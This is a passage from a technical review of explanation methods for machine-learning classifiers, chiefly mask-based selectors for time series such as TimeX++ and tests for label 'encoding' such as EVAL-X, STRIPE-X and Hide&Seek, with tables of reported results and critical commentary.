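The evidence can also be a duration or a shape. In first-degree atrioventricular block, one of the nine findings in the heart study by Arends and colleagues, the electrical signal takes too long to travel from the upper to the lower chambers of the heart. This lengthens the interval between the start of the P wave and the start of the QRS complex. A mask can mark the two waves or the flat stretch between them, but neither selection shows that the interval is too long. Arends and colleagues note a similar problem with the T wave, where a highlight could refer to the wave's height, its shape or the interval that ends with it.

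Frequencies are even harder to find. If a classifier tells walking from running by the number of steps per second, the difference shows in any few seconds of the recording but not in a single reading. One solution is to choose different features. Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, review a study that described brain recordings by the strength of each frequency band in each region of the scalp. For one recording labelled "working", the fast gamma band had the largest weights, up to 36%. Such an explanation identifies the frequency but not when it occurred.

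### From Dynamask to TimeX++

Dynamask, published in 2021, fades unselected readings into an average of their neighbours in time instead of setting them to zero. It is slow because it runs a separate search for every recording. In timing tests by Zheng and colleagues, it took about 650 times as long as a trained selector on PAM and over 4,000 times as long on Boiler, a data set for detecting mechanical faults. These figures leave out the selector's training, which took 3 to 15 minutes per run.

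TimeX, which Queen and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a selector and replaces the parts it leaves out with noise. The classifier was not trained on such recordings, so TimeX also trains a copy of it to reproduce the original outputs on them. This requires access to the classifier's parameters, and the copy may learn something the original did not.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this danger with a recording of independent coin flips, each +1 or −1. The output is "yes" if the nth flip is +1, so the nth flip is the right explanation. But a selector could keep a +1 from anywhere in the recording when the output is "no", and a −1 when it is "yes". A predictor trained alongside the selector can learn this code and predict the output perfectly from irrelevant flips.

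Liu and colleagues call this code an optimal solution of the bottleneck objective because the kept value carries only one bit, but this ignores the information in its position. If the selector keeps the first suitable flip in a long recording, its position carries about two more bits, so the nth flip, which carries one bit in total, still scores better under the exact objective. The mask penalties used in practice, however, are the same for both selections, because each keeps one reading.

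### How TimeX++ trains its selector

TimeX++, the method of Liu and colleagues, prevents the predictor from learning a code by using the original classifier, unchanged, as the predictor. Each training step has four parts:

1. The extractor, a transformer network, reads the recording and gives every cell a probability of being kept. It then draws a mask of ones and zeros. Gradients pass back through this draw as if the mask had contained the probabilities themselves, a shortcut called the straight-through estimator.
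2. Random noise replaces the dropped readings. It has the mean and spread that each cell has across the data set.
3. A second network, the generator, receives the mask and the full recording and produces a new, more realistic recording.
4. The classifier processes the new recording, and the loss compares the resulting class probabilities with the original ones.

With X for the original recording, X̃ for the generated one and f for the classifier, the loss is

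D(f(X), f(X̃)) + α(mask penalty + continuity penalty) + β(realism term + distance term).

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The realism term compares the distribution of the generated recordings with that of real ones. The distance term is the average squared difference between the generated recording and the noise-filled one.

The continuity penalty adds up the differences between the keep probabilities of neighbouring moments. An unbroken stretch in the middle of a recording adds two units to the penalty, one at each end, however long it is, while 25 scattered readings add 50. The penalty therefore favours selections that a cardiologist can read, which a prior with independent entries doesn't.

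TimeX++ replaces the information term with a mask penalty, partly to remove the preference for low-entropy features. But with the penalty's default prior rate of 0.5, nothing in the loss pushes an irrelevant reading's keep probability much below one half. TimeX++ is therefore better understood as a way to rank readings than to find a small subset, and its main tests measure the ranking.

The generator often makes the recordings more realistic, but not always by much. On SeqComb-UV, an artificial data set, the KL divergence from real data was 0.06 for generated recordings and 0.33 for recordings with gaps filled by averages. On LowVar, another artificial set, the figures were 0.54 and 0.57. Zheng and colleagues write that the realism term eliminates the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the LowVar result doesn't support this claim.

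### A generator that receives the whole recording

Because the generator receives the full recording, it could copy the original, and the classifier would then return the same output whatever the mask selected. Only the distance term discourages this new trivial solution, by pulling the dropped positions toward noise.

Zheng and colleagues report results for training with one term left out at a time. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the correct readings rank nearer the top and is 1 for a perfect ranking.

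| Term left out | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | Heart recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.660 |
| Realism | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.642 |
| Distance to the noise-filled recording | 0.194 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| Match with the classifier's output | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.621 |

Without the distance term, the ranking collapses on all three data sets, as it would if the generator were copying. The term may not block copying completely, because it averages squared differences over the whole recording, so a small change that the classifier is very sensitive to would barely increase it. Giving the generator only the kept readings would be a stricter design.

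The last row is more worrying. The selector was trained without the classifier's output, which enters the published loss through only one term. It still scored 0.621 on the heart recordings, where the correct answer is the QRS complex, perhaps because this is the most prominent part of the trace and noise does not resemble it closely. A high score on this test is therefore little evidence that the selection explains the classifier. On the two artificial data sets, by contrast, the score depends heavily on the classifier's output.

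### Tests with known answers

Each artificial data set contains 6,100 recordings in which the readings that determine the class are known. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer classifier on each set and compared the rankings.

| Data | TimeX++ | TimeX | Integrated Gradients | Dynamask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes, 1 channel | 0.891 | 0.832 | 0.752 | 0.220 |
| SeqComb-UV, 1 channel | 0.847 | 0.712 | 0.576 | 0.442 |
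| SeqComb-MV, 4 channels | 0.759 | 0.688 | 0.330 | 0.314 |
| LowVar, 2 channels | 0.947 | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.139 |
| Heart recordings, 1 channel | 0.660 | 0.472 | 0.418 | 0.328 |

TimeX++ leads in every row. The 2026 paper by Zheng and colleagues repeats these figures, so they count as only one set of results. On the heart recordings, even the selector trained without the classifier's output would have come second.

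TimeX++'s lead also depends on the classifier. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the transformer with an LSTM, a recurrent network, TimeX++ dropped to 0.405 on SeqComb-MV. With a convolutional network on FreqShapes, Integrated Gradients outscored TimeX++, 0.991 to 0.913.

TimeX++ found only 46% of the QRS readings on average across all thresholds. Liu and colleagues give such recall figures less weight because the signals are redundant. This is reasonable for a method that looks for sufficient evidence, since part of a wave may be enough to preserve the prediction. But it also means that a user shouldn't assume the evidence ends where the selection does.

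In a case study on flooding in Florida, Liu and colleagues had to judge the explanations by their plausibility. Each recording covers 168 hours of 13 measurements, such as water levels, rainfall and gate openings along a river. TimeX++ highlighted high water and open gates, which makes hydrological sense. However, a recording is labelled "flood" if the water at a particular station ever exceeds a threshold, and that station's level is one of the 13 measurements. A single reading above the threshold would therefore be enough to determine the label, and the case study doesn't show whether the classifier needed the gate data.

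### Filling with averages or with zeros

For real recordings, where the decisive parts are not known in advance, Liu and colleagues removed the 10% of readings that each method ranked highest and filled the gaps once with averages and once with zeros. The table shows how well the classifier still separated the classes, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing. Lower values mean that the removed readings mattered more. Each cell gives the result for averages first, then for zeros.

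| Data | Random | Dynamask | TimeX | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM (activities) | 0.979 / 0.979 | 0.778 / 0.777 | 0.749 / 0.754 | 0.717 / 0.775 |
| Epilepsy (brain recordings) | 0.939 / 0.940 | 0.816 / 0.361 | 0.852 / 0.454 | 0.845 / 0.355 |
| Boiler (mechanical faults) | 0.814 / 0.895 | 0.808 / 0.555 | 0.563 / 0.416 | 0.385 / 0.361 |
| Wafer (industrial sensors) | 0.993 / 0.992 | 0.488 / 0.488 | 0.463 / 0.465 | 0.410 / 0.400 |
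| Freezer (sensors) | 0.772 / 0.775 | 0.452 / 0.355 | 0.469 / 0.465 | 0.379 / 0.377 |

The three methods clearly beat random removal in every case except Dynamask on Boiler with averages, which scored about the same (0.808) as random removal (0.814). On Epilepsy, the values that replace the removed readings matter more than the choice of method. The classifier still separates the classes fairly well when averages replace TimeX++'s top readings (0.845), but does worse than guessing when zeros replace them (0.355).

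A value below 0.5 means the altered recordings tend to look like the wrong class. This can happen because each selection removes the evidence for that recording's own class, or because a run of zeros resembles the other class. The ranking is the same under both fillings, so the gap between 0.845 and 0.355 comes from the filling.

The ranking of the methods also changes with the filling. On PAM, TimeX++ is best with averages but falls behind TimeX with zeros. On Epilepsy, Dynamask is best with averages but nearly tied with TimeX++ with zeros. Liu and colleagues suggest that zeros may suit these classifiers better, because zero filling gave TimeX++ its best average rank. But a larger drop isn't a reason to prefer a filling, since an unrealistic filling can cause one by itself.

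Two pairs of results in their table also match to four decimal places, including the spread. Dynamask on Epilepsy matches TimeX++ on Boiler, and TimeX on Wafer matches TimeX on Freezer, all with zeros. At least one entry in each pair is probably a copying error.

### A counterfactual confined to the mask

A counterfactual is an altered version of the input that the classifier assigns to a different class. It can show which property of the signal matters, which a mask leaves out. If lowering the T wave changes the class but shifting it doesn't, the classifier is using the wave's height. Arends and colleagues consider counterfactuals a promising next step for heart recordings, but they didn't test any.

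The framework that Zheng and colleagues published in August 2026 derives both kinds of explanation from one bottleneck objective. For the counterfactual, the extractor proposes a mask M and a second generator proposes a change E for every reading. The altered recording is

X + M × E,

so readings outside the mask stay exactly as they were. During training, the method also adds some variation based on a random recording from the target class, and penalises any part of it that falls outside the mask. The loss rewards the altered recording for reaching the target class.

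The restriction is meant to prevent tiny, meaningless changes spread over the whole recording from fooling the classifier. Zheng and colleagues also claim that the restriction gives the attribution mask causal support, because a change inside the mask changes the prediction. This would follow if both explanations used the same mask, but the published procedure trains either for attribution, with a default prior rate of 0.5, or for counterfactuals, with a default of 0.1. The two masks can therefore differ, and a successful counterfactual inside one doesn't confirm the other.

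Using a single mask for both would create a different problem. With the earlier OR classifier, one feature is enough to preserve the prediction, but changing that feature alone cannot alter it, so a shared mask would have to grow until it covered both features.

The table compares counterfactuals for the heart recordings. The last column gives the change averaged over all readings, including those that stayed the same.

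| Method | Reached the target class (%) | Probability of the target class | Readings changed (%) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 100 | 0.94 | 100 | 0.275 |
| AB-CF | 100 | 0.84 | 70 | 0.189 |
| CONFETTI | 98 | 0.51 | 29 | 0.080 |
| M-CELS | 23 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 85 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.251 |

TimeX++ changes only 8% of the readings, but by about 3 units each, compared with about 0.3 for CoMTE, AB-CF and CONFETTI. These figures are the average change divided by the share of readings changed. The loss limits where changes occur more strictly than how large they are. A cardiologist may find one strongly altered stretch easier to understand than a faint change everywhere, if the result still looks like a heartbeat.

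Zheng and colleagues also added random noise to the finished counterfactuals. On FreqShapes and LowVar, over 80% still reached the target class when the noise affected half of the time steps. This is reasonable evidence that the counterfactuals don't rely on fragile, meaningless changes, though large changes should survive noise better than small ones.

### What practitioners use, and how stable it is

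In activity recognition, Kundu and colleagues find that explanation methods applied after training dominate, and that maps of feature importance are the most common output. They describe SHAP and Grad-CAM as widely adopted and cite many uses of LIME. Bottleneck masks are not the standard tool in sensor work. Engineers also use feature-importance scores to choose sensors. In one project on people working with farm robots, SHAP showed that magnetometers worn on the torso mattered most, which guided sensor placement.

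Several of the reviewed studies found that LIME's explanations vary when channels are strongly correlated. When two channels carry nearly the same signal, LIME's linear model can split the importance between them in many ways. For smart homes, one group developed LIME+, which adds up importance over time to highlight sensors that matter throughout a long activity.

The heart study by Arends and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and several variants of SHAP, but no bottleneck method. Its data set has 873,710 median beats, which are representative heartbeats, each computed from a ten-second recording. The researchers used nearly all of them to train the classifiers, and the test set has 1,351. For each of nine findings, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting values. They found low agreement between methods and also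 measured three other things.

The first was whether a method gives similar maps for the ten networks. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods, with a low of 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM and a high of 0.82 for SmoothGrad. A low correlation means that a map from one network is weak evidence about the disease, but not necessarily that the method is flawed, because equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of the beat.

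They then replaced the weights of a network that detects atrial fibrillation with random ones, layer by layer. Most maps lost all resemblance to the originals, but those from SmoothGrad, Saliency and Guided Backpropagation still looked somewhat similar, so part of what these three methods show doesn't come from what the network learned.

Finally, they replaced the highest-scoring 30% of readings with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus noise. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.95 on intact beats. It fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad and about 0.75 for most methods, but only to 0.92 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad did best on two tests and poorly on another. Its maps may agree across the ten networks partly because they reflect the shape of the heartbeat, which is the same for every network.

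These numbers don't apply to TimeX++, but the tests can be repeated with any method. A trained selector adds a source of variation, since its random starting values can affect the result. The ablation that removes the classifier's output resembles the test with random weights, and it hardly worsened the selection on heart recordings. Training the selector against a randomised classifier would show directly how much of the selector's mask depends on the network it is supposed to explain.

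### Removing channels from a brain recording

Ramaiah, Nomani and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Self‐Supervised Temporal Transformer for Participant‐Level Classification of Depressive Symptoms*, ran a deletion test on whole electrode channels. Their classifier uses recordings of the brain at rest to separate 29 young adults with elevated depressive symptoms from 73 with few. They ranked the channels with GradientSHAP, a gradient-based scoring method. Removing the top five channels lowered the average predicted probability of elevated symptoms by 0.18, compared with 0.06 for five random channels. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.07 to 0.17.

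The comparison with random electrodes makes this result more informative than the drop of 0.18 alone. However, the test covers only participants with elevated symptoms whom the classifier had identified correctly, who number 21 in the pooled results. The top five electrodes also lie in a front-to-back line along the middle of the head. Neighbouring electrodes pick up similar signals, so, as with compact patches of a 3D scan, a randomly chosen group of five neighbouring electrodes would be a fairer comparison than five scattered ones.

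Ramaiah and colleagues also used the network's attention weights to look for the moments that mattered. Relevance was highest from 300 to 750 and from 1,150 to 1,650 milliseconds into each two-second window, and this pattern was fairly stable across training runs. But the participants were resting, so the start of a window doesn't correspond to any event. The windows also overlap by a second, so a moment 1,200 milliseconds into one window is 200 milliseconds into the next. The same brain activity is then inside a relevant interval in the first window and outside both intervals in the second. The stable pattern therefore probably reflects how the network treats positions in a window, not when something happened in the brain.

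## Can the choice of subset give the answer away?

Many methods train a second network to predict the class from the selected features. This network can learn to infer the class from the positions of those features, whatever their values, which researchers call encoding. TimeX++ uses the original classifier as its predictor so that no second network can learn such a code.

### One irrelevant feature is enough

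Suppose an input has six features, each a fair coin toss recorded as +1 or −1. The class is A if an even number of the last four are −1, and B otherwise, so working out the class from the values requires all four. The first two features have nothing to do with the class. The selector receives the whole input, so it can work out the class. It keeps only feature 1 for class A and only feature 2 for class B, and replaces the rest with zeros. A predictor trained alongside this selector learns that a non-zero first feature means A, and is right every time.

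The bottleneck objective rewards this code, as does the mask penalty, here with a prior rate of 0.1:

| Selection | Bits about output | Bits about input | Score at β = 0.1 | Mask penalty (bits) | Score with mask penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four relevant features | 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 13.6 | −0.36 |
| One irrelevant feature | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.59 |

The coded selection carries only 2 bits about the input, one from the position and one from the coin's value. In the code that Liu and colleagues describe, the real evidence is a single reading, so the exact objective still favours the right answer. Here the evidence is spread over four features, so the exact objective favours the code.

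*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives an example for text, in which the selector picks a full stop if the prediction is positive and a comma if it is negative. Researchers working on text often call this problem degeneration. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) lists several earlier remedies, such as adding modules with access to the full text or training the two networks at different learning rates.

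*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports degeneration in most cases with its own network, often through the choice of the first sentence. To counter this, it compares where the selected sentences fall for each class and discards versions of the network for which the classes differ by more than 20% in certain parts of the document. This check takes little computation, but it detects only selections that reveal the class through their position. It could also reject legitimate selections, for instance if positive reviews tend to put their verdict first.

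### Two proofs and a single pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that a jointly trained selector and predictor do best by encoding the class in the choice of features. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the class, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty grows with the number of features kept. Under these conditions, the best selector keeps at most one feature per input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are 784 ways to keep one pixel, and the selector needs only ten of them to encode the digit. If the class is uncertain, different masks can stand for different probabilities.

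A medical diagnosis rarely meets the first condition, but the class that a trained classifier predicts always does, because the classifier computes it from the input. Training on the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels therefore doesn't prevent the choice of subset from giving the answer away.

L2X shows that this happens in practice. With a single selected pixel per image, its predictor identified 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly.

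The second proof concerns features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call these control flow features (later work calls them switch features) and give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. The switch is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, images of the heart are informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can keep the relevant image and omit troponin, since the predictor can infer from the choice of image whether troponin was abnormal. A doctor reading the explanation wouldn't learn that troponin mattered.

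### REAL-X and EVAL-X

REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' remedy, trains the predictor on random subsets that keep each feature with probability 0.5. In the six-coin example, feature 1 then appears alone equally often with both classes, so the predictor learns that it is uninformative, and the selector can no longer encode the class in its choice of subset. The predictor and selector normally train side by side, but the predictor never trains on the selector's subsets. Fully training the predictor before the selector gave similar results.

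EVAL-X trains a separate predictor in the same way and uses it to evaluate any method's selections. If the method's own predictor is much more accurate than the EVAL-X predictor, that suggests the method is encoding the answer in its choice of features. Retraining a network on the selected features wouldn't expose the encoding, because the new network could learn it too.

Jethani and colleagues first used three artificial data sets with 11 features. The sign of the eleventh feature determines which of two formulas sets the label's probability, and the two formulas use different features. As a control, they built BASE-X, which shares REAL-X's penalty and gradient technique but trains its predictor jointly with the selector. The table shows how often each method selected the eleventh feature.

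| Data set | REAL-X (%) | BASE-X (%) | INVASE (%) | L2X (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 35.0 | 41.1 | 24.3 |
| Second | 100 | 24.5 | 47.2 | 31.2 |
| Third | 100 | 27.2 | 37.6 | 61.5 |

The low figures for BASE-X show that REAL-X succeeds because its predictor is trained separately. The drawback is that REAL-X selects more irrelevant features, which made up as much as 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE. Leaving out the switch hardly affected EVAL-X's accuracy. On the first data set, it was 68.6% with REAL-X's selections and 68.4% with L2X's, although L2X had selected the switch for only a quarter of the inputs.

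The differences were much larger on images. The chest X-ray task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones, with 300 test images. Two radiologists also ranked the methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether they provided enough information for the diagnosis, with 1 as the best rank.

| Method | Digits: own predictor (%) | Digits: EVAL-X (%) | X-rays: own predictor (%) | X-rays: EVAL-X (%) | Radiologists' average rank |
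|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 | 1.08 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 | 2.29 |

With L2X's selections, EVAL-X does little better than guessing among ten digits. BASE-X encoded some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting few or no pixels. The radiologists strongly preferred REAL-X, whose selections followed the margins of the heart. However, their ranking measures whether a selection is useful to a doctor and doesn't establish whether a classifier relied on it.

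A drop under EVAL-X doesn't prove that the selection encodes the label. Jethani and colleagues observed that INVASE tended to select the same pixels for every digit, and a mask that never changes can't encode the label. Part of INVASE's drop may therefore come from error in EVAL-X. The random masks used to train EVAL-X nearly always keep between 340 and 440 of the 784 pixels, so its training included almost no images with only a few pixels left. On the artificial data, Jethani and colleagues could check EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for every possible subset. EVAL-X slightly underestimated how well the selections predicted the label, but REAL-X ranked first under both evaluations.

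### A definition of encoding

An explanation shows a reader which features the method selected and what values they have. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding as the selection providing information about the label beyond what the values provide. Let x_v be the values of a set of features v, and let E_v be 1 if the method selects exactly that set and 0 otherwise. The method encodes if, for more than a negligible share of its explanations, the label and E_v are dependent given x_v.

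In the six-coin example, a value of +1 for feature 1 leaves both classes equally likely, but the selector's choice of feature 1 makes class A certain. A method can't encode the class in its choice if it always selects the same features or if its choice depends only on irrelevant noise.

The definition also covers selections of relevant features. Puli and colleagues use an example with three fair coins that show 0 or 1. If the third coin shows 1, the label copies the first coin with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it copies the second coin with the same probability. One explanation method selects whichever coin the label copies and omits the third. If the first coin shows 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. Once the reader knows that the method selected the first coin, this probability rises to 0.9, because the selection reveals the value of the third coin.

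### Why EVAL-X is a weak detector

Puli and colleagues call a test a weak detector if no encoding explanation can achieve its best possible score, and a strong detector if it also scores every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector when its score is the average log-probability of the label. To get the best score, the selected values must predict the label as well as the whole input does, so knowing which features were selected adds no information about the label.

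People usually want short explanations, however, and a size limit can put the best score out of reach. EVAL-X may then prefer an encoding explanation. STRIPE-X, the test that Puli and colleagues propose instead, subtracts a penalty for the leak:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α E[I(E_v;Y|x_v)].

The expectation is the average information, in nats, that the choice of features adds about the label once their values are known. The table shows the results of both tests for the three coins, with α = 20.

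| Selection | Encodes? | EVAL-X | Leak (nats) | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The third coin and the one the label copies | No | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin the label copies | Yes | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always the first coin | No | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always the third coin | No | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

Among selections of a single coin, EVAL-X gives the encoding selection the highest score, while STRIPE-X ranks it last. ROAR doesn't detect the code and gives this selection the best possible score, because the remaining coins reveal nothing about the label.

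STRIPE-X is provably a strong detector because a large enough α puts any encoding explanation below any non-encoding one. The smaller the leak, the larger α must be. Puli and colleagues used α = 20 in all their experiments, which for a label with two classes guarantees the right order only when the leak is above about 0.035 nats. Estimating the leak also requires an extra network that predicts E_v with and without the label, and α multiplies any error in the estimate.

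A repeat of the test used images with two animals, in which a colour determines whether the upper or the lower one sets the label, cat or dog. Under EVAL-X, selecting the animal that sets the label, without the colour, scored −0.41, and always selecting the lower animal scored −0.61. STRIPE-X reversed the order, with scores of −0.87 and −0.61.

REAL-X encodes under such a limit too. When it could select only one of an image's four patches, it chose the relevant animal and omitted the colour across the whole data set. Separate training stops the predictor from learning a code, but REAL-X can still leave out the switch. In the three-coin example, adding the switch improves the log-probability by only 0.12 nats, so REAL-X would omit it whenever the penalty per feature exceeds that amount. It found every switch in the 2021 experiment partly because the penalty there was low enough.

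### Explanations written by a language model

Puli and colleagues also tested explanations from the language model Llama 3. They generated 10,000 film reviews, each describing the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another. A second sentence determines whether the adjectives stay as they are or are swapped, and therefore which one applies to the film. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and for the words in the review that explained its answer.

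In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence. For the five most common selections, the EVAL-X score was −0.50 and the leak was 0.11 nats, which gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78. Apart from estimation error, every non-encoding explanation scores at least −0.69 on this task.

The prompt told the model to include all the words it had looked at, but also to select as few words as possible. These instructions conflict, so the model may have left words out partly to keep its selection short. The result comes from one model, one prompt and reviews built around a switch, so it doesn't show how often such explanations encode in ordinary use.

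### Hide&Seek and leakage through the mask

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) prove a more general result about switches. Suppose a feature affects the label only through its sign. A selector can drop the feature whenever it is negative, and the predictor can learn that a blank means "negative". The predictions are as good as before, but the subset is smaller whenever the value is negative, so the total loss falls by the penalty per feature times the probability of a negative value. A selector that always includes every relevant feature therefore does not minimize the loss.

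The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The label depends on the feature whatever values the other features have, but only through the range in which the feature's value falls.
- The penalty is low enough that a selector without a code would always keep the feature.
- The predictor can recognise a blank. A symbol outside the feature's normal range works, as does any fixed number if the feature is continuous, since an exact match with a real value has zero probability.
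- The predictor trains together with the selector and is flexible enough to learn the code.

The theorem allows any number of classes, unlike the first proof of Jethani and colleagues, and it covers numerical outputs. It also lets branches share features, unlike their second proof. But the theorem's second assumption can't hold exactly in Ellinson and colleagues' own artificial data, because for some inputs the label's probability is close to its overall average, and selecting nothing is then best at any fixed penalty.

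A code can omit the switch at least as often as the switch falls in its most common range. If the switch is equally likely to be positive or negative, that is at least 50% of inputs. This corollary shows only that such a code exists, and training may not find it.

Hide&Seek still trains the two networks together but avoids leaving a recognisable blank. It uses a soft mask and replaces the removed share of each feature with a value from a randomly chosen input. The penalty on the mask starts near zero and grows during training. A feature counts as selected if its mask value exceeds 0.5.

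On three artificial data sets with a switch, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both selected the switch at a median rate of 100%, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. INVASE's result is close to what the corollary predicts. When Ellinson and colleagues added the missing switch to INVASE's selections by hand, the share of relevant features they included rose from 83–90% to over 99.7%, so nearly all of INVASE's omissions were switches. Hide&Seek took five seconds to train and explain 10,000 inputs, REAL-X 76 seconds and INVASE over an hour, though Hide&Seek's networks were also much smaller.

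Its lead is less consistent on harder data. Ellinson and colleagues took the records of 30,000 credit card holders, in which many features are strongly correlated, and generated labels from known formulas. The score below combines the share of relevant features found with the share of selected features that are relevant. A perfect score is 100.

| Formula for the label | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
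|---|---|---|---|
| First, no switch | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Second, no switch | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Third, no switch | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| First or second, depending on age | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| First or third, depending on age | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Second or third, depending on age | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek does best on the data sets with a switch, as its design would suggest, except on one of them when 89 irrelevant features were present, where INVASE scored 84 and Hide&Seek 70. INVASE is also far better on the second formula. Ellinson and colleagues suspect that REAL-X does poorly with small subsets because its predictor trains on masks that keep about half of the features, a weakness it shares with EVAL-X.

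They claim that leakage is impossible in an idealised version of Hide&Seek, with a hard mask and replacement values that fit the selected features. The predictor then can't tell original values from replaced ones, but the selection can still encode the class. Suppose an input consists of two independent fair coins, and the second determines the class. A selector always replaces the second coin with a new toss, but replaces the first only if the two originally differ. The first coin the predictor sees now matches the class 75% of the time, although the original first coin is irrelevant and every combination of coins is as common as before. This code reveals less than visible blanks could, and here selecting the second coin would predict better. But a selector could benefit from such a code if the real evidence were spread over many features.

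The working version also departs from the ideal in two ways. It chooses replacement values without regard to the other features, and it counts a feature with a mask value of 0.4 as unselected even though 40% of the feature's value gets through. When Ellinson and colleagues tried replacements that fit the other features better, the results were the same or worse.

### Trained predictors and frozen classifiers

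A classifier whose parameters stay fixed can't learn a code, although a selector may still exploit how it happens to respond to the filling. Which bottleneck methods are vulnerable to a learned code therefore depends on what trains together with the selector:

| Methods | What produces the prediction | Can it learn a code? |
|---|---|---|
| VIBI, SMILE, PointMask, IB-Forecast | A network trained with the selector | Yes |
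| TimeX++ | The fixed classifier, after a trained generator | The generator can |
| IBA, InfoCons | The fixed classifier | No |

This classification is based only on the methods' designs, and Jethani and colleagues didn't test any of these methods. VIBI is the clearest case because it shares L2X's networks and use of zeros. Bang and colleagues measured how often VIBI's predictor agreed with the classifier, but agreement would also be high if the choice of subset encoded the classifier's output. An EVAL-X test with the classifier's outputs as labels would be more informative.

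A trained generator can undo the protection that a fixed classifier provides. For example, if DoRaR's selector always keeps one particular corner pixel for sevens, the network that rebuilds the image can learn to draw a seven whenever it receives that pixel. TimeX++'s generator receives the whole recording, so it doesn't need the selection to encode the class.

Keeping the classifier fixed also doesn't stop a selector from omitting a switch. In the three-coin example, suppose a fixed classifier returns the correct probabilities and random tosses replace the missing coins. If only the first coin is kept and it shows 1, the classifier's average output is 0.7, the same value REAL-X's predictor would return. A selector limited to one coin would again choose the relevant coin and leave out the switch.

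An explanation can also leak the label because the method received it as an input. *Don't be fooled* (2023) distinguishes between methods that use the input and a class to compute an explanation and methods that use only the input, such as REAL-X. Zheng, Chen and colleagues use the correct label to compute their saliency scores for point clouds. If a second network predicts the label well from points chosen with these scores, some of its accuracy may come from the label used to choose them, even though the classifier never changed.

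## Is there one correct subset, and what does it leave out?

A prediction can have several minimal sufficient subsets, which are sufficient subsets with no superfluous features. The OR classifier has two, one for each feature. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" when at least ten of 20 features are 1, and the input is all ones. The prediction then has 184,756 minimal sufficient subsets, one for each way of choosing ten features. A selector that returns a single subset does not show how many others would have done as well.

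### Several sufficient subsets for one review

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced a method that looks for more than one. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the classifier's score at or above a threshold τ when average values replace all other features. The search has three steps:

1. Remove features from the full input one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the highest score, until none remain.
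2. Put features back in the reverse order until the score reaches τ. These features are the first subset.
3. Remove that subset permanently and repeat the search on the other features, until they can no longer reach τ.

The made-up three-feature classifier from the first section returns 0.9 if features 1 and 2 are both present. Otherwise, it returns 0.6 if feature 3 is present and 0.1 if it isn't. With τ = 0.5 and removed features set to zero, the search first drops feature 3 and finds {1, 2}. It then finds {3}, which is smaller, so the first subset found isn't always the smallest. With τ = 0.8, the search finds only {1, 2}.

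The subsets can't share features, which keeps the list short and the search manageable, but the method can miss some sufficient subsets as a result. In the majority example, any two of the three features are sufficient, but the method finds only one pair because the remaining feature isn't enough by itself.

In one of Carter and colleagues' examples, a recurrent network predicted a high aroma rating from a beer review. The method found three separate groups of words, each enough for the prediction. If each group were sufficient in the logicians' strict sense, the hitting-set duality would imply that changing the prediction requires altering at least one word in every group. However, the search takes many evaluations of the classifier, about 41,600 in the first pass alone for a heartbeat with 288 readings.

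Even a full list of subsets describes only one network. Carter and colleagues trained a second, convolutional network on the beer reviews, with similar accuracy, and found that subsets from one network were usually insufficient for the other. Some of the convolutional network's subsets for aroma were only "delicious" or "very nice". Carter and colleagues conclude that this network is worse at telling praise for the aroma from praise for the taste or look. In the heart study, score maps also differed between networks that were identical except for their random starting values.

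### Two correct explanations of a film review

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) compares minimal subsets with Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when the feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features.

Their example is a hand-written model that scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review is "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. Only three words matter, so there are six orders to consider:

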